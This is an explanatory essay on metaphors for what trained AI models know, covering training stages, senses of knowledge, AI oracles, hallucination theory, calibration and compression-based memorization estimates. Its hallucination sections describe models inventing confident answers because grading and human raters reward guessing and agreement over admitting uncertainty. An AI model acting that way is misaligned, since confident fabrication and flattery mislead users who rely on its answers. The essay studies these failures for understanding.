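# Oracle, Copy, Frozen Theory or Proxy: Metaphors for What a Trained AI Model Knows

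## What a trained model is and what a metaphor for it has to explain

A trained machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of numerical settings, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights using data until the function's outputs score well on some measure. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold instead predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and was trained on protein structures that laboratories had measured.

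Language models answer questions on almost any subject, but nobody can tell where an answer came from by looking at a model's billions of weights. So people compare the model to something familiar, such as an oracle, a parrot, a compressed copy of the web, a theory frozen at some date, a library, or a stand-in for human experts. These comparisons conflict, partly over matters of fact: how developers make a model, what happens when it answers, and what people mean when they say it "knows" something.

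### From documents to weights

Training starts with data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model, lists more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The text includes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026. OpenAI added material from partner organizations, text written by its earlier models, and samples of office work it commissioned from experienced professionals. It then filtered the collection for quality, duplicates, illegal content and personal information. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a similar list, plus physical texts the company acquired and records of which answers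 people preferred. This choosing, filtering, rating and commissioning is called curation.

Neither document explains how the data become a model. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has published far more, including the data, code and intermediate versions of six language models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes these models stage by stage.

In pretraining, the longest stage, the weights start from values that carry no information about language. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text runs "at 3,000 meters water boils at about" and the document continues with "90". The program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave "90", which is large if that probability was low and close to zero if it was high. It then shifts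 the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The K2 Team's largest model went through 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the smaller ones went through 22 trillion.

Pretraining doesn't check whether a sentence is true. The K2 Team regards each token as a label for the text before it, so "2+2=5" is one wrong label among many right ones. The team therefore keeps machine-written documents that contain mistakes, and it never checked most of the roughly ten trillion machine-written tokens in its training data. Pretraining fits the model to the overall pattern of the documents, including their errors. A true statement gets a high probability if enough of the text supports it.

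A further stage, which the team call mid-training, continues the same exercise on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text. During its first part, the average penalty fell from 0.81 to 0.65, so the model's typical probability for the actual next token rose from about 44 to about 52 percent. Between the end of the first part and the end of the fourth, the largest model's score rose from 81.3 to 92.5 percent on a mathematics competition, but only from 89.1 to 89.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This fits the team's view that pretraining supplies most of what a model knows, though MMLU leaves little room to improve, since the best rival in their comparison scored 92.8.

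Post-training then changes how the model behaves. For the largest K2 model, the team trained separate versions for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each version attempted tasks, a checking program scored the outcomes, and the training made successful behavior more likely, which is called reinforcement learning. The team then merged the versions into one and trained the result on demonstrations. The rewards in reinforcement learning can come from different places. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes one method that takes them from a second model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and a newer one that uses a fixed rule to compare the answer with a reference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before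 it replies. The International AI Safety Report finds, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training. A metaphor that fits only next-token prediction therefore leaves out a growing part of how current models come to answer as they do.

After that the weights normally stay as they are. Praising an answer doesn't change the model, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on an AI news site, points out. Anthropic may train on conversations if the user allows it, but that is a separate round of training. Developers are cautious about updating the weights partly because information is spread across the whole network, so adjusting them for something new tends to overwrite what was there before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In a March 2026 paper, summarized in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't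 learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik consider the halt in learning a basic defect of present systems.

Because training stops, a model's training data has a cutoff date. OpenAI finished collecting GPT-6 Astra's training data by August 6, 2026, and released the model on September 3. Until OpenAI trains Astra again, the model can take account of events after the cutoff only if a user or a search tool adds text about them to the conversation.

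There is at least one reported exception to fixed weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of its own weights and gained 6.6 percentage points on problems it had not seen. The evidence is thin so far. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that the work covers one family of models and mainly mathematics, and that the newspaper's reporters found no independent replication. It adds that every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

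### One question, four routes to the answer

A language model asked for the boiling point of water at 3,000 meters above sea level will probably answer, correctly, about 90 degrees Celsius. It could have reached that answer in several ways.

The training data may contain that exact sentence, perhaps hundreds of times, in a hiking guide or a cookbook for mountain kitchens. Pretraining then raises the probability of "90" after those words, and the model reproduces the sentence more or less word for word, which is called memorization.

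The model may instead have picked up a regularity. Recipes, physics tables and travelers' accounts give the boiling point of water in many towns and on many mountains, and these figures fit a rough rule that the boiling point drops by one degree for every 300 meters or so of altitude. Weights that encode something like this rule will also give a good answer for 2,730 meters, even if no document mentions that height.

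The answer may also come from outside the weights. Many chatbots run a search first and give the model the pages they find along with the question, a technique known as retrieval. Without it, the model works from its weights alone. GenLaw's *Metaphors*, a page from a project on generative AI and law, treats this as the main difference between a language model and a search engine: the engine looks up entries in a database, whereas the model has no direct access to its training data when it answers. Retrieval combines the two, so the model still uses its weights to read a page, but the answer comes from the page and may repeat any misprint in it.

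The fourth possibility is that the model works it out. Air pressure at 3,000 meters is about 70 kilopascals, against 101 at sea level. A standard formula from thermodynamics, the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, links pressure to boiling temperature:

1/T = 1/T₀ − (R/L) · ln(P/P₀)

Here T₀ is the boiling point at sea level (373 kelvin), P/P₀ is the ratio of the two pressures, R is the gas constant and L is the heat needed to vaporize one mole of water. The result is about 363 kelvin, or 90 degrees Celsius. Training with checked rewards strengthens the tendency to write out such steps, because attempts that include them are more likely to end in an answer the checker accepts. The formula very likely came from textbooks in the pretraining data, so this route draws on the others.

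All four routes lead to the same number, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. Changing the question can help distinguish them. For example, an airliner flying at 11,000 meters keeps its cabin at the air pressure found at about 2,000 meters. For a kettle boiling in that cabin, the altitude rule gives 63 degrees, while a calculation based on pressure gives the correct answer, 93. The model may have seen kettles on planes in its training data, so one such case is weak evidence compared with a series of them. Researchers can also search the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) released its language model's training data along with the weights, so that researchers can trace the model's reasoning back to documents. A matching sentence shows that the model could have learned the answer from it, but the model may still have computed the answer.

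### Three senses of "knows"

When people say that a model knows the boiling point, they often mean only that it answers correctly. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, uses a similar definition, in which a model has mastered a fact if it can fill in the crucial word when that word is blanked out of a statement of the fact.

One correct completion is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a reworded version with Hamburg. The paper works out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a language model. The strictest account of belief among them requires the model to also accept everything that follows logically from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. No person meets that standard.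 A looser definition, from the philosopher J. L. Austin, requires only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right. A model that knows the boiling point in Austin's sense should also answer that lentils take longer to cook in an open pot at 3,000 meters. This kind of reliability comes in degrees, and anyone can measure it by asking enough questions.

A second sense concerns what the weights hold, regardless of what the model answers. A model that gives Berlin for one wording of a question and Hamburg for another evidently has the information somewhere but doesn't always produce it. A model can also answer perfectly from a retrieved page when its weights hold nothing on the subject. "Hold" is a loose word here, and doesn't mean that a fact is stored as a sentence in one place. Fierro and colleagues report that some researchers had looked for the parts of a network involved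 in memorizing, but that none, as far as they knew, had found a distinct component where knowledge is stored.

The most demanding sense is understanding why something is so. Water boils when its vapor pressure equals the pressure of the surrounding air, which falls with height, so it boils at a lower temperature higher up. A model can produce that explanation from memory as easily as the number. Success on cases like the airliner is better evidence of understanding, since a memorized explanation does not by itself give the new figure. Philosophers' definitions come close to this sense. One of the five requires a justification, which a model might supply by citing a source or writing out its reasoning, but Fierro and colleagues consider it unsettled which of these should count.

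In a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge. Two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it knows anything, so it helps to choose a definition before judging a metaphor.

### How a metaphor works, and what to ask of one

A metaphor applies what people know about a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one, which highlights some features of the unfamiliar thing and hides others. In 1985 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum described the AI programs of his day as standing on a plateau of knowledge. They were powerful as long as the user stayed on top and useless one step past the edge, whereas a human expert's competence would decline gradually. Brigitte Nerlich, who collects metaphors about science, quotes the remark in *Hunting for AI metaphors* on the blog Making Science Public.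 The image vividly shows how the programs' knowledge runs out, but not how people built that knowledge or whether it is sound.

Even ordinary technical terms work this way. "Training" suggests teaching a dog with treats, and GenLaw accepts the comparison for rewards, since both processes favor whatever scores well. It objects that a dog moves from easy tricks to hard ones, whereas a model typically has no such curriculum and is scored by a single formula throughout. That describes pretraining well enough, but a metaphor can fit better or worse as engineers change the thing it describes. The objection applies less well to the K2 models, whose makers changed the data from stage to stage and, in post-training, replaced next-token prediction with scores for finished tasks.

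Nerlich also warns that a metaphor can give people an illusion of knowledge. She once called a book "pop-tart philosophy" to a German friend who had never seen a pop-tart, and he learned nothing from the phrase. The failure is harder to notice with AI metaphors, because everyone has some idea of what an oracle or a parrot is and can feel satisfied without having learned anything about the model. Four questions help to avoid this.

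1. *Where does the knowledge come from?* The candidates include the people who wrote the documents, the people who selected them, earlier models that wrote more, a checking program that rewarded some attempts over others, and a web page that a search tool fetched a second ago.
2. *What form does it take?* A stored sentence, a rule of thumb about altitude and a procedure for calculating from pressure are different things, even when all of them yield 90 degrees.
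3. *How far does it reach beyond the data?* The stored sentence covers one height. The rule covers most mountains and fails in the airliner, and the procedure handles both.
4. *What grounds are there for trusting it?* A reader can compare a fetched page with its source and can check a calculation line by line. A bare figure from the weights offers neither, and the reader has to go by how often the model has been right on similar questions.

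## The model as an oracle: answers without reasons

Someone who accepts a figure from a model without seeing a source or any working is treating the model as an oracle. Writers on AI use the word "oracle" in at least four ways, which differ on where the answers come from and why anyone should believe them.

### Four kinds of oracle

At Delphi in ancient Greece, a priestess answered visitors' questions, and the visitors believed that the god Apollo spoke through her. They could test her answers even though they couldn't ask Apollo how he knew. The Greek historian Herodotus says that Croesus, king of Lydia, sent messengers to several oracles to ask what he was doing on a particular day. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot, and Delphi got it right. Croesus then asked Delphi whether to attack Persia. Delphi answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire, so he went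 to war and brought down his own empire.

The mathematician Alan Turing borrowed the word "oracle" for a thought experiment in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He had already described the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols by following a table of rules, and had proved that there are mathematical questions no such machine can answer. He now imagined a machine with one extra internal state. When the machine enters that state, it outputs a string of symbols that encodes a yes-or-no question about numbers. An oracle supplies the true answer, which determines which of two paths the machine follows next. Turing declined to explain how the oracle works, "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". He then showed that even with an oracle's help, no machine can work out, for every machine of the same kind, whether it will go on printing digits forever.

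Turing's oracle always gives the right answer because he assumed that it would. Computer scientists now use the word for any black box that they assume solves a given problem in one step, whether or not a real machine could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* objects to treating Turing's oracle as a component that someone might build, since it would be infinitely more powerful than any computer. A trained model is a computer program, so it can't be an oracle in Turing's sense, and calling it one wrongly suggests that its answers are always right. Turing didn't expect that of real computers, and said in a 1947 talk quoted in the encyclopedia that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

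In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They worried that a system far more intelligent than people could direct the future according to flawed goals, and a general solution to this problem had proved harder to find than expected. They concluded that even confining the system to answers, which looks safer, presents considerable challenges. An answer can still do damage if people act on it, and the definition doesn't require an oracle's answers to be true. Many current models, including the K2 models, don't fit the definition because they also run searches and operate other software.

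*A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses "oracle" in a different sense, for a black-box algorithm that accurately predicts measurements without revealing how it gets from input to output. Such an oracle lacks an intelligible theory, meaning one whose typical consequences a scientist can recognize without doing the exact calculation. The physics of boiling is intelligible in this sense, because anyone who knows it can tell that water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain before working out how much lower. The best-known oracle of this kind is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 protein model, which predicts protein structures with superhuman accuracy but does not directly contribute a theory of folding.

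### A good track record as a reason

The best argument for trusting such a predictor comes from reliabilism, the philosophical view that people are justified in a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A driver can trust a good fuel gauge without knowing how it works. Durán and Formanek applied this view to computer simulations in 2018, and Buijsman and Durán explain in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (2024) that the same reasoning carries over to machine learning. A person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable model, even if the model is opaque, meaning that the person doesn't know every step that matters to the result. The evidence for reliability includes the model's history of successes and failures, but also tests of the program, checks that its results survive small changes in the setup, and the judgment of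 experts.

AlphaFold 2 performed very well in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict the structures of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median error for a protein's backbone was just under one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. This record gives biologists grounds to accept its predictions, although nobody can read off from the weights why the network predicted a particular shape. Requiring an explanation as well would rule out much of ordinary science, since researchers constantly rely on instruments and software whose inner workings they have never examined.

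Some opacity is harmless. Kaiser and colleagues borrow the philosopher Emily Sullivan's example of a program that computes factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Programmers can write it in two quite different ways, and a physicist who needs the number has no reason to care which one they chose. On Sullivan's account, scientists are uneasy about a network like AlphaFold because nobody has established whether the steps inside it correspond to anything real in proteins.

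That uneasiness matters less while the predictions are right. Skolnick and colleagues, whom Buijsman and Durán quote, attribute AlphaFold's success to its training data. They describe the library of known structures for single protein domains, the stretches of a protein that fold as a unit, as "essentially complete". Laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins by 2021, and a new structure will nearly always resemble one already measured. AlphaFold does have problems with proteins that can take more than one shape.

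Perrakis and Sixma use hemoglobin to illustrate what AlphaFold has learned. Hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, consists of several chains, each wrapped around an iron-containing molecule called heme. AlphaFold accurately predicts the fold of a single chain with no heme, an object that would never exist in nature. It learned from finished structures, so it can predict the finished shape even when its input leaves out the conditions that produce that shape.

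A model that is accurate on familiar cases can fail on new ones that don't resemble them. In 2018, Rasp and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate part of a climate model, using examples generated by a slower physical simulation. The network was very accurate on test cases like those examples, but it failed when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 degrees Celsius above the ones in its training data. This failure matters because people want climate models to predict what happens in a warmer world. The philosopher Kawamleh argued in 2021 that machine-learning models had all failed to generalize on this task because they didn't represent the physical processes involved. Croesus made a similar mistake when he tested Delphi on a simple question about the present and then trusted it on an ambiguous one about the future.

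Reliabilists can reply that the climate network was unreliable at high temperatures, so their theory gave no reason to trust it there. That is true, but it would have helped users to know this beforehand. Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain how to combine the various signs of reliability, or how to find the range of cases over which a model is reliable. Symons and Alvarado want trust in simulations to rest partly on established theory, not only on a record of success. AlphaFold suggests this is too strict, since biologists have good grounds for using it without a theory of folding. But those grounds include the completeness of the library of known structures as well as the model's record. The record is evidence that the model works, and the library's completeness is a reason to expect it to keep working on new proteins. Users of a general-purpose language model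 rarely have a comparable reason to expect continued success.

### An oracle that has read the literature

Scientists hope AI will do much more than predict protein structures. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) analyzed recent publications from many disciplines about how AI could improve research. The publications discussed AI in general or particular methods such as large language models, and Messeri and Crockett sorted the hopes they found by stage of research. The "Oracle" would help at the start of a project. Scientists have too many papers to read, the papers vary in quality, and readers tend to pick those that support their own hypotheses. The Oracle would search, judge and summarize the literature without this bias, and suggest new hypotheses. The other categories are the Surrogate, which generates data and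 might replace human research subjects, the Quant, which analyzes data, and the Arbiter, which reviews finished papers.

The categories describe ambitions. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* (2024), an interview with both researchers, Messeri says scientists are exploring these uses but not necessarily succeeding at them.

Messeri and Crockett's main argument is that people who trust an Oracle may believe they understand more than they do. They describe three illusions:

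- *Explanatory depth*: a scientist has an accurate answer and mistakes it for an explanation. A biologist with a good AlphaFold structure might think she understands folding. Kaiser and colleagues quote the chemist Alan Fersht on this point: finding the pathway by which a protein folds is a different challenge from predicting its structure.
- *Exploratory breadth*: scientists study the questions that AI tools handle well and come to think that these are all the questions there are.
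- *Objectivity*: they assume that the tool has no point of view, or that it represents everybody's, although it carries the viewpoints of its training data and its developers.

The evidence is strongest for the illusion of explanatory depth. In experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, without any basis. People who searched the internet for explanations mistook what they could look up for what they knew, and students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated their own knowledge. These findings don't establish that specialists make the same mistake in their own field, and Messeri and Crockett say it is an open question whether expertise protects against it.

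They rely more on argument for the other two illusions. They compare science to farming, where planting a single crop is efficient until a pest arrives. They also cite a precedent from social science, where the rise of online studies made questionnaires more common than observations of behavior, because questionnaires are easy to put online. It seems plausible that AI tools will have a similar effect on which questions scientists choose, but the precedent doesn't show how large the effect will be or whether scientists will fail to notice it.

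Messeri and Crockett accept that textbooks and search engines can also create the illusion of explanatory depth, which psychologists described long before language models. Crockett argues in the interview that AI is different because researchers in many fields may come to depend on the same few underlying models, so one error can spread to all of them.

The illusion of objectivity is also where the comparison with an oracle misleads most. Delphi's visitors thought the answers came from a god, whereas a language model's answers come from the people who wrote and curated its training data. Messeri says in the interview that AI models represent the views of the people who developed them. That goes too far if it means every answer reflects a developer's opinion, since the training text comes from vast numbers of writers who disagree with one another. But developers do decide what to include and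 what to reward. Messeri and Crockett estimate that choosing the data and designing the training take dozens or even hundreds of judgments, and users of the finished tool see none of them.

### Why models make up answers

Messeri and Crockett think the illusions they describe would persist even if models stopped inventing things, but models still produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Three popular chatbots, working without web search, each gave a different title for his doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or year right. These few examples can't establish how common hallucinations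 are, but the paper also works out a minimum rate to expect after pretraining.

The derivation starts from an easier task. Take an equal mix of true statements from the training text and randomly chosen false ones, and sort them into true and false. A language model can do this if one counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, if the training text contains no errors,

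error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. The misclassification rate is the share of statements it wrongly classifies as true or false. V and E are the numbers of plausible true and false statements, and the threshold is 1/E. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make this difference small, so a model that can't recognize false statements will also produce them.

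For birthdays, wrong dates outnumber the right one by 364 to 1, so V/E is tiny. Nothing in a person's name indicates the date. If the training data don't contain it, the model can sort true from false no better than chance, so its misclassification rate is about one half. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100 percent for such birthdays.

The paper estimates how many birthdays are missing using an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. A butterfly collector who has caught many species exactly once should expect to find more new species, because single catches suggest that the collection is incomplete. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many facts the data leave out. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

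This holds even when the training documents are free of errors, as the derivation assumes, and whether or not the model produces one word at a time. However, the model must imitate the whole range of its training text. A model that always answered "I don't know" or only recited documents would make no errors, but it would be a poor imitation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a broader 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, even where a computer could work it out. The proof rules out a model as perfect as Turing's oracle, but not one that errs very rarely.

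Post-training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues note that several methods reduce hallucinations. They blame the remaining hallucinations on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model knows 60 of the answers. If it leaves the rest blank, it scores 60. If it guesses, it will get about 10 more right and 30 wrong, and score 70. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would bring its score back to 60. Kalai and colleagues want changes of this kind in the tests that developers already compete on, because a few extra tests for hallucination wouldn't outweigh all the others.

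Human ratings can have the same effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so a model can earn more reward for a plausible invention than for admitting that it doesn't know. *The System Hallucination Scale* notes that raters also prefer answers that agree with them, which is one reason to expect a leading question to get a different answer from a neutral one. Rewording alone can also change the answer, as with the capital of Germany, but a person who asks only once won't notice.

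### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Made-up answers would do less harm if the model marked its doubtful answers. To do this, it has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be right.

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could assess their own answers. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites this as evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. By contrast, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be correct. These findings can both be true, because a model may have information about its own uncertainty that training for confident-sounding answers keeps out of its replies. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions also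 doesn't guarantee good calibration on open questions, where the model has to produce the candidate answers itself.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would have a δ, their measure of calibration error, of zero even if it had learned nothing about the language. A model that gave each day of the year a 1/365 probability of being somebody's birthday would also be perfectly calibrated, but useless for finding the date. If a user made it pick one, it would be wrong 364 times out of 365. Seeing the low probability would warn the user, but a chatbot that replies "15 June" leaves it out.

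Users can sometimes detect a guess by asking the same question several times. Three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts are a strong sign of guessing, and researchers have based methods for detecting hallucinations on such inconsistencies. These methods miss errors that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception that is common in the training data.

### When checking is cheap

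Defenders of AI oracles can reply that none of this matters if people check the answers. The strength of that reply depends on how hard it is to check an answer compared with finding it some other way.

The reply works very well for formal proofs. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so the author's reliability doesn't matter. If a model produced a thousand bad proofs and one good one, the program would accept only the good one. This is why recent mathematical results from AI can deserve more trust than the models that produced them. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. People can also check answers to some smaller problems without trusting the source. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some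 searching, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

Kalai's birthday is at the other extreme, because the only way to check it is to find a record of it, and someone who has the record doesn't need the model. A dissertation title is slightly easier to check, because the user can type it into a library catalogue, though searching for the author's name would have worked as well. Retrieval helps with facts like these, since the user can open the page the answer came from.

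Answers to historical questions are often harder to check than a single fact. A historian can quickly confirm that a letter exists and contains the words quoted in a model's answer. If the answer is that the letter was typical of its time, she has to read many other letters to check it. If the answer is that nobody at the time objected to a law, she has to look for objections wherever they might be, which is the research she hoped to avoid.

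Medical advice also varies in how easily it can be checked. A pharmacist can compare a standard dose with a published guideline in a minute. Whether a particular patient should stop taking a blood thinner before an operation depends on the patient's history and the type of surgery, and a doctor who knows enough to check the answer could have answered the question themselves. Following the advice and waiting to see what happens is dangerous, and it proves little, because patients sometimes recover after bad advice and get worse after good advice.

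People also consult an oracle mostly about subjects they don't know. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that people trust AI more outside their own field, where they are least able to spot a result that is too good to be true.

Checking a sample of a model's answers takes less work than checking all of them. If a laboratory measures 100 randomly chosen protein structures and the model got all of them right, the laboratory can be about 95 percent confident that the model is wrong on fewer than 3 percent of proteins like those. A hospital could test a model the same way on past cases whose outcomes it knows. Its doctors would then know how often the model had been right, but they would still have to decide whether the next patient is like the ones in the sample.

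## The model as a copy: parrots, compressed files and memorized text

The oracle metaphor doesn't explain where a model's answers come from. In two other well-known metaphors, the parrot and the compressed file, the answers come from the training text, and the model is a kind of copy of it. People often conflate the two, but the parrot metaphor is about meaning, while the compressed file metaphor is about storage.

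Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to go together but "without any reference to meaning".

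The writer Ted Chiang made the claim about storage in a New Yorker essay of February 2023, where he called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. The JPEG format shrinks a picture file by discarding fine detail, so software can rebuild only an approximation. Chiang's main example is a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company, where workers noticed in 2013 that it had changed a floor plan. On the original, the three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but on the copy all three measured 14.13. The machine saved space by storing only one version of patches that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as the same patch. It printed the wrong numbers crisply, without the smudging that would have alerted a reader. Chiang thinks a chatbot's made-up facts are the same kind of fault, in which the model fills a gap left by compression with something that looks right.

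Either claim could be true without the other. An actor who knows *Hamlet* by heart has a copy of the play in his memory and also understands it. A program that picks each word based only on the previous two does so without reference to meaning, but it stores no passage longer than three words. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to both metaphors but grants that each is true in a sense, which for Chiang's metaphor is partly mathematical.

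### Why predicting text amounts to compressing it

Claude Shannon worked out the connection between prediction and compression in 1948. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model. If the model gives the next token probability p, the sender can encode that token in about −log₂ p bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1). A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, a token with probability 1/8 takes three, and a token with probability near 1 takes almost none.

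Take a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and a message of four. A sender who has no idea which tokens are likely must spend 10 bits on each, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which makes 40 bits. Now suppose a model gives the four tokens that actually occur probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The message costs

1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits.

Arithmetic coding achieves this. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps only the part that belongs to the token that occurs, here half the interval. The sender then divides that half among the possible second tokens in the same way and keeps a quarter of it, and so on. The last interval has a width of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/128, so about seven binary digits are enough to pick out a number inside it. The receiver runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way,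 and recovers the exact text by checking at each step which token's part contains the number. Rounding adds a bit or two to the whole message, however long it is.

The penalty in pretraining measures how many bits it would take to encode the text using the model's predictions, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. Early in mid-training, for example, the K2 model's predictions improved enough to shorten the encoding of its training text from about 1.17 bits per token to 0.94.

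Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They compared real models with ordinary compression programs on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small pieces of photographs and recorded speech. The figures give the compressed file's size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
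| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million weights) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |

These percentages leave out the size of the models. The receiver needs the weights as well, and Llama 2's take up about 14 gigabytes. If they count as part of the file, the compressed Wikipedia comes to 1,408.9 percent of the original. For the small model, counting the weights raises the figure only from 17.0 to 17.7 percent.

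This makes a language model a very good compressor, which is different from a compressed copy. Recovering the exact text requires both the weights and the encoded message, so Chiang's comparison has to be about what the weights hold on their own. The results on photographs and speech are also hard to explain if the model only stores text. Llama 2 learned mainly from text, which doesn't give the brightness of the next pixel in a photograph, so the model has to pick up the pattern from the earlier pixels. The small Wikipedia model couldn't do that, and its image and sound files were more than twice as large as the originals.

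### How much text fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and no string helped predict another. If a trained model can encode one of these strings in 200 bits, its weights must supply the other 504. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the strings. As they added training data, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, for models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights. Doubling the memory used for each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

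Estimates of how much a model can store per weight depend on the setup. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed a model invented facts 1,000 times each and found 2 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested another family of models on random data and found only 0.78. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 for earlier research. All of these figures come from experiments with artificial data, and nobody has shown that the same number holds for the largest commercial models.

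Even a rough figure is enough to test the idea of a full copy, though. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion weights. At 3.6 bits each, they can store

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes of text, some 17,000 times as much as the model's weights can hold. Llama 2, the best compressor in the table, shrinks Wikipedia only about elevenfold. Even if Llama 3's weights held only text compressed that much, they would have room for less than 0.1% of the training data. The model therefore can't retain the exact wording of almost any of its training text.

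But 3.6 gigabytes could still hold about 13,000 novels the length of *The Great Gatsby* (about 271,000 characters) without any compression. Even at 0.78 bits per weight, the model could hold almost 3,000. Facts also take up less space than the sentences that express them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than there is in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A model could therefore have memorized thousands of books, but its capacity alone doesn't show whether it has memorized any.

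How models use this space depends on the data. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages instead of noise, the models memorized individual passages until they ran out of room. With more text than that, they stored less about each passage and got better at predicting new ones. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can't store every passage separately has to store what the passages have in common, which is the general patterns of language and the world. They had removed duplicates from the text with unusual care. Once the training set was large enough, their models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen, so the remaining successes came from predicting well from general patterns.

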